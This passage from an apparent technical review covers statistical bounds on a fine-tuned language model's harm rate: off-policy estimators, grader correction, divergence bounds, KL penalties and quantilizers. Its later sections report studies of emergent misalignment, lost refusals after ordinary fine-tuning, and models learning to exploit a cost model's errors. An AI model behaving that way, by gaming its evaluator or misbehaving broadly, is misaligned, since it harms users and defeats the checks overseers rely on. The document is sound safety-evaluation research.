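Tran-The and colleagues report the opposite ranking. They compared policy restriction with methods that may also try unsupported actions, using a simulated problem with 20 actions and three classification datasets with 6 to 26 classes. Policy restriction came last in every comparison, partly because the other methods could collect new data. On the simulated problem, it did worse as more actions lost support. The two studies also removed different kinds of actions. Sachdeva and colleagues removed those to which a trained model gave low probability, which were mostly bad ones, whereas Tran-The and colleagues removed actions at random, so with 80% of them missing, the best action was missing in about 80% of situations.

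Either kind of gap could occur with a fine-tuned language model. A may never give a reply because the reply is bad, or because A did not yet have the shop's returns policy. Policy restriction is a good choice if the gaps contain mostly bad replies, but otherwise it may prevent the developer from teaching B anything useful.

Both papers measure how good the learned policy is, not how tight a bound on it is. For a harm bound, restricting actions would make B's unsupported mass zero, and restricting policies would limit the bound to R + κ. Neither paper tests a κ close to the 0.007% that a tolerance of 0.01% allows.

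### From a few actions to free text

These tests are much easier than bounding the harm of a language model. The yeast test has four actions and CIFAR10 has ten. Khan and colleagues describe each situation with five or eight numbers, and most of the new policy's behaviour in their tests stays inside the log's support. Sachdeva and colleagues remove far more actions, but only ones the old policy would have taken less than 1% of the time.

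Khan and colleagues also apply the smoothness assumption to one article at a time, comparing the visitors who might see it. The equivalent for a language model would be to take one reply and compare the prompts that A might answer with it. This could work for a fixed refusal sentence, but long replies almost never recur, so there would be no other prompts to compare. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes actions that are missing from the log in some situations from actions that are missing in all of them. It explains that existing remedies for missing support, including those of Sachdeva and colleagues, rely on seeing each action somewhere in the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the same point and adds that pessimistic methods do not aim to solve the problem of new actions.

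A bound for text therefore has to assume smoothness across replies. The closest statistical work is on treatments that vary continuously, such as doses. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) assumes a limit on how fast the average outcome can change with the treatment, and allows treatments made up of several numbers. It mainly addresses hidden reasons for choosing a treatment, which A's log doesn't have, but the Lipschitz formula is much the same. A developer could apply it to replies by treating each reply's embedding as the treatment.

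Harm may change too abruptly between replies for this to help. A grader gives each reply a 0 or a 1, whereas a visitor's chance of clicking can vary gradually. In the earlier example, changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg makes a harmless reply dangerous. If the two replies' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.999, as edited numbers did in *RAGShield*, they are about 0.045 apart, where the largest possible distance is 2. L must then be at least 22. With L that large, a clean reply puts no limit on the harm of any reply more than 0.045 away, so the bound counts nearly all new replies as harmful.

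Measuring distance by words doesn't solve this. Suppose the distance between two 500-token replies is the share of tokens that differ. If changing one token can make a reply dangerous, L has to be at least 500. A clean reply then gives no information about any reply that differs from it, so the Lipschitz bound reduces to exact matching. Khan and colleagues similarly warn that, with distances between categories, outcomes may be smooth only for large values of L.

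High dimension loosens the bound even if harm changes gradually. If 100,000 logged points are spread evenly over a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a new point is typically about 0.07 from its nearest logged neighbour. At L = 1, a harmless neighbour then limits the new point's harm rate to about 7%. In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is about 3 away, so the limit is 100%. Small differences in many directions add up to a large distance, and 100,000 points are far too few to fill the space. Real embeddings are not spread evenly and may vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the bound could loosen less. But compressing them into a few dimensions can put a safe and a dangerous reply at almost the same point, which raises L again.

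We don't need L if we assume that harm moves in one direction. Khan and colleagues show that their approach also works if outcomes rise steadily with something like a patient's risk score. A record of no harm at a high dose would then cover lower doses of the same drug, but not the higher doses a developer would worry about.

*Bellman–Whitney Envelopes* (Saravanan and Salla) extends the smoothness bound to tasks with several steps by working backwards from the last step, as pessimistic value iteration does. Under an additional condition on how the steps fit together, the method gives the exact range the data allow, and with a single step it matches the one-step smoothness bound. This partly answers the open problem of sequences with missing steps, but the method still needs a value of L that holds where the log has no data.

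A developer could run a known-answer test on a language model's log by hiding all replies on one topic, bounding their harm rate from the rest, and comparing the bound with the hidden grades. The test can show that L is too small only if some hidden replies are harmful. A's log has no harmful replies, so every bound would pass, including one computed with L set to 0.

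## Scoring a new language model with another model's rated replies

A smoothness bound needs a limit on how quickly harm can change from one reply to a similar one, and for free text nobody knows that limit. Some studies that score one language model with ratings of another's replies avoid this problem by restricting both models to a short list of replies that people have already ranked. Others have an automatic grader score the new model's replies and use the old ratings to correct the grader.

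### Ranked replies from a fixed list

Developers usually collect new human ratings each time they retrain a model. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether they could use ratings of an earlier model's replies instead. In their setting, the earlier model, or logging model, draws an ordered list of replies to each prompt from a fixed set, and a person ranks the replies by preference. A model's value is the probability that the reply it lists first is also the person's favourite.

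The model-based estimator fits a reward model to the logged rankings and uses it to predict how often people would agree with the new model. The basic model-free estimator uses importance weighting, where the weight is the ratio of the two models' probabilities of producing the whole ordered list. Seven replies can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so these ratios vary widely.

A better version ignores the order of the listed replies, assuming that a person's preference depends only on which replies are on the list. Suppose the list has two replies, which the new model gives 30% and 10% of the time, and the person prefers the first. The new model's score for that prompt is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The estimator weights this score by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of producing that set of replies. If the list contains every possible reply, both probabilities are 1, so the weighting has no effect.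 Two other estimators combine the reward model with weighting, one for each kind of weighting.

On simulated data, combining the reward model with set weighting gave the lowest error when the reward model had the right form. When the researchers added noise to the reward model's inputs, the reward model alone became less accurate than weighting. Their language-model test used 500 prompts from the public Nectar dataset, each with seven replies from popular models. Phi-3 was the logging model and Llama 3 was the new one, and the researchers also evaluated mixtures of the two. Weighting whole lists was the least accurate method throughout, and weighting sets was the most accurate for lists of three or more. For lists of two, the reward model did well, but people liked the two best replies about equally on most prompts, so a constant guess of 50% would have too. The paper shows these errors only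 as curves, and it measures how far the evaluated model is from Phi-3 only by the share of Llama 3 in the mixture.

The test used seven existing replies, so neither Phi-3 nor Llama 3 had to write any. The researchers computed the probability that each model gives to these replies and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. Any other reply Llama 3 might give therefore doesn't affect the result, and the unsupported mass is 0% by construction. Rankings also give little information about harm, because people can rank one dangerous reply above another.

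### Correcting an automatic grader with old ratings

Later studies dropped the fixed list. The new model writes its own replies, a grader (usually another language model) scores them, and ratings of older replies correct the grader's errors:

estimate = average grader score on the new replies + weighted average of (human rating − grader score) on the old replies.

With equal weights, this is prediction-powered inference, a standard way to combine a few human ratings with many automatic ones. Xiang and colleagues prove that its average error equals the difference between the grader's average errors on the old and the new replies. If the grader overlooks harm in 0.1% of A's replies and 2% of B's, and raises no false alarms, the correction adds 0.1 percentage points and the estimate of B's harm rate is still 1.9 points too low. Their own method reduces this error with embedding-based weights.

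They tested it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. The old model was Koala-13B, an early open chat model, and the new one was GPT-4, which won 75.5% of its comparisons with four other models. With 1,600 rated comparisons for Koala and five small graders, the average error in GPT-4's estimated win rate was 2.9 percentage points when the graders voted and 4.9 when a trained network combined their scores. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, as the only grader, the error was 15.3 points. On a second dataset, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, the average error was about 9 to 10 points.

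These errors are large for a safety decision. The smallest in the main comparison was 1 percentage point, which is as large as a harm tolerance of 1%. Errors might be smaller for rare outcomes, but the study didn't test any. The errors also depended on the embedding. On Chatbot Arena, simple word counts gave lower errors than a neural embedding in three of four settings, but an error about four times as high in the fourth.

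The correction becomes less effective as the difference between the two models grows. In simulations, it removed about 88% of the error left by equal weights at the smallest shift, but only 34% at the largest. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the correction is a weighted average of the recorded grader errors. In the running example, all of A's 100,000 replies are harmless. If the grader passes every one, all the recorded errors are 0, so the correction is 0 whatever the weights. The estimate for B is then the share of B's replies that the grader flags.

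*The Partial Testimony of Logs* addresses a different flaw in old ratings. In ordinary usage logs, people choose which model to use, so a reader who likes short summaries may pick a concise model and also rate it highly. The paper proves that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with new replies to stored prompts, can determine each model's average rating. The usage log then only reduces statistical error. But the proof covers only models in the experiment, so B would first need ratings of its own.

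### Replies unlike those used to check the grader

A grader can score any reply from B, including one that A could never have given. The worst-case assumption then applies to replies for which nobody has measured the grader's errors, whether or not those replies are in A's log.

Suppose B writes 100,000 new replies. Of these, 90,000 are familiar, meaning they resemble replies that people used to check the grader, and the grader misses 10% of the harmful ones. The other 10,000 are unfamiliar, and the grader misses an unknown share m of the harmful ones. It flags 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar replies, and people confirm that all 100 are harmful. The 90 flagged familiar replies are 90% of the harmful familiar ones, so about 100 familiar replies are harmful. By the same reasoning, about 10/(1 − m) unfamiliar replies are harmful.

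| Share of harm missed on unfamiliar replies | Harmful unfamiliar replies | B's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 20 | 0.12% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10.1% |

The first row assumes that the grader works equally well on both kinds of reply. The last row assumes the worst case, that every unfamiliar reply is harmful. It has the same form as the earlier bound R + u, with the share of unfamiliar replies in place of the unsupported mass. That share can be much smaller, because a developer can check a grader on replies from many models. B's answers about a shop's returns policy may be missing from A's log but similar to other shops' answers on which people have checked the grader. But the developer still has to decide what counts as familiar, and a reply that changes a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg may look familiar when it isn't.

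The same uncertainty remains if the grader flags none of n replies. The rule of three then limits the share that are both harmful and caught to 3/n, so the harm rate is at most 3/(n(1 − m)), where m is the share of harmful replies the grader misses. For 100,000 replies, that is 0.0033% if m is 10% and 0.3% if m is 99%. Measuring m requires harmful replies, and the grader would have to catch 29 out of 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that m is at most 10%. For unfamiliar kinds of reply, the developer may have no harmful examples, and invented ones may be easier to catch than the ones B produces.

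The developer can avoid this by having people check replies that the grader passed. If they grade a random 300 of the 9,990 unflagged unfamiliar replies and find no harm, at most about 1% of the 9,990, or about 100, are harmful. Adding the 100 harmful familiar replies and the 10 flagged unfamiliar ones gives a bound of 0.21% instead of 10.1%, if the figure for familiar replies is exact. Without the grader, people would have to grade about 1,400 replies and find no harm to reach the same bound.

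Landesberg and Narayan propose a similar audit. They calibrate a cheap judge on one configuration's replies, then use a small sample of expert grades from each other configuration to test whether the judge's average error is still zero. Three configurations passed. On the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, the judge overrated replies by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the audit detected this. They recommend 50 to 200 expert grades per configuration, which is too few to reliably detect rare harm. If a grader overlooks harm in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing such a reply.

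The worked example also assumed that people check every flag. Otherwise the developer has to correct for false alarms, usually with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

harm rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

If a model's true harm rate is 0.1%, and the grader misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the grader flags about 1.09% of all replies and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the formula assumes a 1% false-alarm rate when the rate on this model's replies is 1.1%, it returns 0.21%, and if the rate is 0.9%, the result is negative.

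In Landesberg and Narayan's test on human preferences, this formula gave 95% intervals of about ±13.5 percentage points, compared with ±1.5 for their calibrated judge. But the formula stayed accurate when the win rate differed between the calibration and test data, while the calibrated judge was off by up to 14 points. This matters for harm because developers often collect extra harmful examples to check a grader.

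Fine-tuning can also make a grader less reliable on familiar replies. Suppose 1% of A's replies are harmful and the grader misses a tenth of them. The developer then trains A until the grader flags nothing. If the training removes only the harm that the grader catches, 0.1% of replies are still harmful, and the grader's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100% even though the model has learned no new kind of reply.

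In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model is trained to score well with a reward model fitted to people's preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and corrects for the change in the language model's replies. On a summarisation task, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the usual method. A variant listed in the paper as the usual method with a new KL term reached 67.5%, so the corrected reward model may explain only part of the gain. These comparisons were scored by another reward model, so they don't show whether people would agree.

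### A safety test that can reject the trained model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use pessimism during training and then test the result. They start with people's comparisons of replies and fit a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Their method then does the following:

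1. It divides the prompts into a training part and a safety part.
2. It trains a candidate model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost, plus a margin, below a limit.
3. It uses the safety part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost.
4. It returns the candidate if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

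The bound in step 3 is the average cost plus t · s/√m, where m is the number of replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With the paper's 4,000 safety prompts and a permitted error of 10%, the bound is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the average. Step 2 deliberately uses a wider margin, because a model that trains repeatedly on the same data can look safer on that data than it is. With batches of 128 replies, that margin would be about half a standard deviation, so a candidate that stays within the training limit will probably pass the test.

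The guarantee requires the candidate model to write the replies used in the safety test, because the proof treats their costs as unbiased estimates of the candidate's own average cost. The paper's pseudocode is less clear, since it takes both prompts and replies from the safety part and shows no step in which the candidate generates anything. If those were stored replies, every candidate would get the same result. If the candidate generates them, as the proof requires, step 3 is an ordinary evaluation of the new model, and older replies contribute evidence only through the cost model.

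The bound applies to the cost model's average score, which can differ from real harm even if the statistics are correct. The cost model learns only which of two replies is more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would leave its training objective unchanged but could make a safe model fail a limit of 0. Safe RLHF, which this method builds on, adds training terms that push the costs of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in the objective makes 0 the boundary between harmful and harmless.

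The average cost can also be low even when some replies are harmful. If 95% of replies have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, well within a limit of 0. Because the candidate trains against the same cost model that later tests it, it may also learn to give harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe. Separate safety prompts protect against luck in the choice of prompts, but they don't stop the candidate from learning to exploit the cost model's errors.

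Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they ran it 30 times with the smallest model, a limit of 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, this would bound the failure rate at 9.5% with 95% confidence, but they resampled the same data. The method never returned "No Solution Found", so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

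In single runs at the stricter limits of −9 and −12, Safe RLHF failed both and the new method met both. The cost model again decided which models were safe. As an outside check, GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' Llama replies to 100 prompts. It judged the new method's reply less harmful for 46% of prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29%, with ties on the rest. The comparison supports the claim that the new method reduces harm, but it doesn't measure either model's harm rate.

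### Errors outside the confidence intervals

Landesberg and Narayan show how misleading an interval can be when it ignores the grader's errors. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals from uncalibrated judge scores never contained the true value, and scoring more replies would have narrowed them around the wrong number. Intervals that used a calibrated judge but ignored the uncertainty in the calibration contained the true value 15% to 52% of the time. Allowing for this uncertainty raised that to between 70% and 89%, and a method that also corrected the bias from calibration reached 93% to 99%. The true value was the average score from GPT-5, which stood in for human experts, so even the best intervals don't account for GPT-5's mistakes.

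| Method | Uncertainty it reports | Errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues | Standard errors of the measured errors | Replies outside the fixed list; the difference between preference and harm |
| Xiang and colleagues | Spread over repeated runs, but no confidence interval | Grader errors of a kind absent from the old ratings; sudden changes in grader error between similar replies |
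| Landesberg and Narayan | Intervals that cover sampling and judge calibration | Changes in judge error too small or rare for the audit; mistakes by GPT-5 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Upper bound that covers the sampling of prompts and replies | Cost-model errors; later changes in users' prompts |

Using human harm grades instead of the cost model would remove the cost model's errors from the last row, but it would also require a different formula for the bound. If people graded 4,000 fresh replies and found none harmful, the standard deviation would be 0 and the t-based bound would be 0%, which no finite sample can justify. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any scores within a fixed range and would give 1.7% at 90% confidence. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives about 0.06% at the same confidence.

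## How far harm can rise when fine-tuning stays close to the evaluated model

Grading B's own replies requires people, a trusted grader or both. If fine-tuning has barely changed the model, A's harm rate might be enough evidence. A developer could try to keep B inside a behavioural envelope, the range of behaviour that earlier evaluations tested. How much extra harm an envelope allows depends heavily on how the developer measures B's closeness to A.

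### Four bounds from A's harm rate

We assume that both models answer the same prompts, and write *a* for A's harm rate and *b* for B's. All four bounds below rise with *a*, so the developer can replace *a* with the 0.003% upper bound from A's clean log.

The simplest envelope is the cap C on the likelihood ratio described earlier, which gives

b ≤ C · a.

With C = 2, B's harm rate is at most 0.006%.

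Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of replies. The harmful replies form one such set, so

b ≤ a + TV.

A total variation of 0.05 gives a bound of about 5%, because all of that change could consist of harmless replies turning into harmful ones.

For the chi-square divergence χ², the bound is the earlier one based on the second moment of the likelihood ratio, 1 + χ². It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. B's harm rate is the average of w · h over A's replies, the average of w² is 1 + χ², and the average of h² is a because h is 0 or 1. Therefore

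b ≤ √((1 + χ²) · a).

For χ² = 1, the formula gives a bound of about 0.8%. The bound is loose for small changes, since it is 0.55% even when B is identical to A. Applying the same inequality to w − 1 gives b ≤ a + √(χ² · a), which equals A's rate when χ² is 0 and about 0.55% when χ² is 1.

The KL divergence needs one more step. Suppose we sort every reply into two groups, harmful and harmless, and ignore all other differences. Ignoring detail can't increase a KL divergence, so

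b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ KL(B ∥ A).

The bound is the largest b that satisfies this, and a computer can find it by trial and error. A divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a bound of about 0.5%. Many textbooks use a shortcut called Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which gives a total variation of 0.1 and a bound of 10%. This bound is twenty times looser here because Pinsker's inequality does not depend on how rare harm is under A.

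| Measure of closeness | Example value | Bound on B's harm rate | Largest value for a 1% tolerance | Largest value for a 0.01% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 2 | 0.006% | 333 | 3.3 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | about 5% | 0.01 | 0.00007 |
| Chi-square divergence | 1 | about 0.55% | 3.3 | 0.00016 |
| KL(B ∥ A), in nats | 0.02 | about 0.5% | 0.048 | 0.00005 |

The KL bound can't be improved without more information. A model that makes every harmful reply about 160 times as likely as A does, and every harmless reply slightly less likely, is only 0.02 nats from A.

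Long replies make the KL bound much looser, because the divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that B writes. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token reply reaches 5 nats, and the bound on the harm rate is about 55%. At 10.4 nats the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. To keep the bound within a 1% tolerance, a 500-token reply can diverge by only about 0.0001 nats per token.

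In the earlier example of 5% changes to each token's probability, the KL divergence of 0.63 nats gives a bound of about 9%, compared with about 0.3% from the coverage profile.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters, as it does in the coverage profile. If the developer knows only that KL(A ∥ B) is 0.02 nats, B's harm rate can reach 2%, and at 5 nats it can exceed 99%.

### Quantilizers and the ratio cap

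Some systems satisfy a ratio cap by construction. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's design for an agent whose goal leaves out something its operators care about. The example is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, draws at random from the best-scoring share q of the actions in a trusted distribution, whereas an ordinary maximiser picks the action with the highest score.

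Let A's replies be the trusted distribution, and let q, the fraction of replies kept, be 10%. The replies with the top 10% of scores become ten times as likely, and the rest disappear. No likelihood ratio exceeds 10, so the harm rate is at most 0.03%, ten times A's rate of 0.003%, even if every harmful reply is in the top tenth. In general the bound is a/q, where a is A's harm rate, and using it doesn't require knowing which replies are harmful. Guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 0.01% requires q to be at least 30%.

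A quantilizer, like the earlier remedy of restricting actions, can only choose among replies that A already gives, so it could not learn a particular shop's returns policy.

A similar guarantee holds when a developer draws 16 replies from A and keeps the highest-scoring one. No reply becomes more than 16 times as likely, so the harm rate is at most 0.048%. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the usual limit on the KL divergence for the best of N samples, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16. A developer who knew only this KL limit could only bound the same system's harm rate at about 23%.

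### What a KL penalty limits

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a KL penalty, so that training maximises the average reward minus β · KL(B ∥ A), where β sets the penalty's strength. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most commonly implement the penalty by comparing the probabilities that the model in training and a fixed reference model assign to the generated tokens.

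In theory, this caps the ratio between each reply's new and old probabilities. The model that exactly maximises the penalised objective multiplies A's probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* points out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. In the worst case, where every harmful reply gets a reward of 1 and every harmless reply gets 0, a harm rate of 0.003% could rise to 0.008% with β = 1.

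Experiments often use much weaker penalties. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning on maths problems, which would allow a harm rate of up to 40%. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, used 0.05, which would allow over 99.9%. A reward for correct arithmetic presumably doesn't favour harmful replies, but in that case the choice of reward, rather than the penalty, keeps harm low.

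Real training also stops short of the exact optimum. If the penalised objective ends no lower than it started, the divergence is at most 1/β nats, because the reward can rise by at most 1. For β = 0.1, that limit is 10 nats, and the harm rate is at most 97%.

Because the penalty is an average, it can stay small even when rare harm becomes much more common. Suppose fine-tuning raises the harm rate from 0.003% to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The divergence is about 0.0025 nats, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.00025 points. A developer who estimates the divergence from 1,000 of B's replies has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful replies, in which case the estimate is slightly below zero.

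Training also applies the penalty only to training prompts, but the four bounds depend on the distance for the prompts that users will send. A model trained on maths problems could stay close to A on maths but still change its answers to medical questions.

The software may not apply the intended penalty either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that even a correct estimate of the divergence can push training in the wrong direction on average, depending on how the code uses it. Some of these set-ups made training unstable. The value of β in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence of how far the finished model is from A.

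Even when measured correctly, the same distance can mean different things for different models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), two sizes of the Pythia model drifted steadily from their starting points without immediate collapse. A third size, at similar KL divergences, showed severe over-optimisation, where a model's score rises while its real quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that with a KL penalty, true quality kept rising only near the starting model, while a method that tracked where the reward model's predictions were reliable could move further away safely.

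Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove a related failure, which they call coverage collapse. Coverage is how readily a model gives the best possible reply, measured by the average number of attempts it needs. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six. Training uses REINFORCE, which the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO build on. The average reward rises throughout, but the number of attempts first grows exponentially as the accepted shortfall in reward shrinks. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve has no noticeable effect until the best reply has almost disappeared.

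The KL penalty can stay small even when fine-tuning removes much of a model's behaviour. Suppose A refuses half the time, and B never refuses but otherwise keeps A's replies in the same proportions. Each remaining reply is twice as likely, so the KL divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, although B has lost half of A's behaviour. The harm rate at most doubles. Coverage collapse therefore shows that training with a KL penalty can remove behaviour the developer wanted to keep, but it is not itself a rise in harm.

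As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version, as they say DeepSeek has done. They prove that this preserves coverage when each round of training is accurate enough. But it also weakens the link to A's log, because the model can move further from A with each round. If every round reaches its exact optimum, t rounds multiply A's probabilities by e^(t·r/β) before rescaling. With β = 1, one round can raise a harm rate of 0.003% to 0.008%, and ten rounds can raise it to 40%. A developer who resets the reference therefore has to keep measuring the distance to A.

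### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reports the KL divergence of whole replies, in nats, for a real post-training run. The most detailed measurements are for single tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, using replies to problems from a mathematics competition. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions after training with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, which is more restrictive.

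The remaining changes mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model, so reinforcement learning may add little unsupported mass. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions.

The total divergence can be large even when few tokens change. If 2% of the tokens in a 500-token reply change by 0.5 nats each, the total is 5 nats, which again allows a harm rate of about 55%. The changed tokens also matter most. When the researchers inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers, they recovered the gains from training. They measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2, even at a token the original model would never produce. Their figures therefore can't go directly into the KL bound.

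### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The clearest warning about drift is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The best-known example is a GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code.

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and trained control models on harmless answers in the same subjects. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with each figure based on one training run.

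| Subject of the training data | Before training | After harmless answers | After harmful answers | After harmful answers, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.08% | 1.34% | 4.01% | 0.38% |
| Law | 0.08% | 0.33% | 25.29% | 2.21% |
| Medicine | 0.08% | 0.00% | 19.75% | 1.58% |
| Security | 0.08% | 0.12% | 26.25% | 2.04% |

The controls suggest that most of the increase came from the harmful content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself, although even harmless code raised the rate. The penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned answers in every subject, but the law model's rate was still about 28 times its original level.

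The two-outcome inequality also gives a minimum distance between two models from their measured harm rates. A rise from 0.08% to 25.29% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats on the test questions, while a rise to 2.21% requires at least 0.05 nats over a whole answer. The true distances may be much larger, but even an envelope of 0.05 nats would not rule out the result Kaczér and colleagues got with the penalty.

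Staying close also kept the model from learning some tasks. The researchers trained the model on arithmetic in which the usual symbols had new meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these tasks, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, which the model could not answer before training.

Another defence worked better, and it did not limit the distance from the original model. The researchers mixed in 5% extra harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them especially low probability. The misaligned share fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the new arithmetic. The content of the training data can therefore matter more than how far the model moves from the original.

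Other replications differ on how common the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect consistently, and it was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues saw it in a model with 7 billion, so the training data and the definition of misalignment probably explain part of the difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the gain on the new task.

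Small details of the data can change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once. Most of that effect turned out to depend on the length of the answers, and once the lengths were evened out, further training could make the model misaligned again.

Emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it after both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, although supervised fine-tuning produced it in far fewer steps. Some of the paper's measures, such as made-up facts, got worse after any fine-tuning, so the researchers subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code.

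*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' questions but misbehave in different ways. A bound on harm under one standard therefore gives little information about harm under another, unless A also has a low measured rate under that other standard.

### Lost refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Models can also lose refusals after harmless training on narrow tasks or very small datasets. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths, film-review sentiment or code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on just 100 ordinary instruction examples substantially disrupted refusals. Choosing examples that conflicted less with the model's safety training reduced the disruption but didn't prevent it.

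The damage can also come suddenly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, and others in which a model seemed stable for several steps and then failed quickly. A developer who tests an early version of B and extrapolates could miss such a drop.

These studies mostly use requests designed to elicit harm, so their harm rates are much higher than those on ordinary traffic. The four bounds still apply to such requests, but A's harm rate and the distance between the models must be measured on the same set of requests.

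One experiment supports the idea that staying close to A helps. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compares training a model on people's answers with training it on its own answers to the same questions. Training on its own answers did far less damage. Those answers were already likely under the original model, so training on them presumably changed it less.

Normal performance on a task is poor evidence that a fine-tuned model has stayed close to the evaluated one. *Continual Calibration* (2026) used sets of candidate answers that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. After one round of fine-tuning on an unrelated task, the share of sets that did so on one language-understanding test fell from 87% to 34%, while accuracy on that test changed by two points. A statistical guarantee calibrated on the old model can therefore fail even when accuracy barely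 changes.

### Measuring distance and harm together

Several studies compare a model's distance from its starting point with changes in its behaviour, but few measure harm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on maths, science or tool use and tested how much they forgot of other skills. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a toy experiment with images of digits and clothing.

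The distance on the new task predicted changes on other tasks, which partly answers the objection that a penalty covers only training prompts. But a fitted curve describes typical models and doesn't limit how much the worst one can change. The best predictor was KL(A ∥ B), the direction that gives the looser harm bound. The tests measured skills such as general knowledge and programming, not the share of harmful replies.

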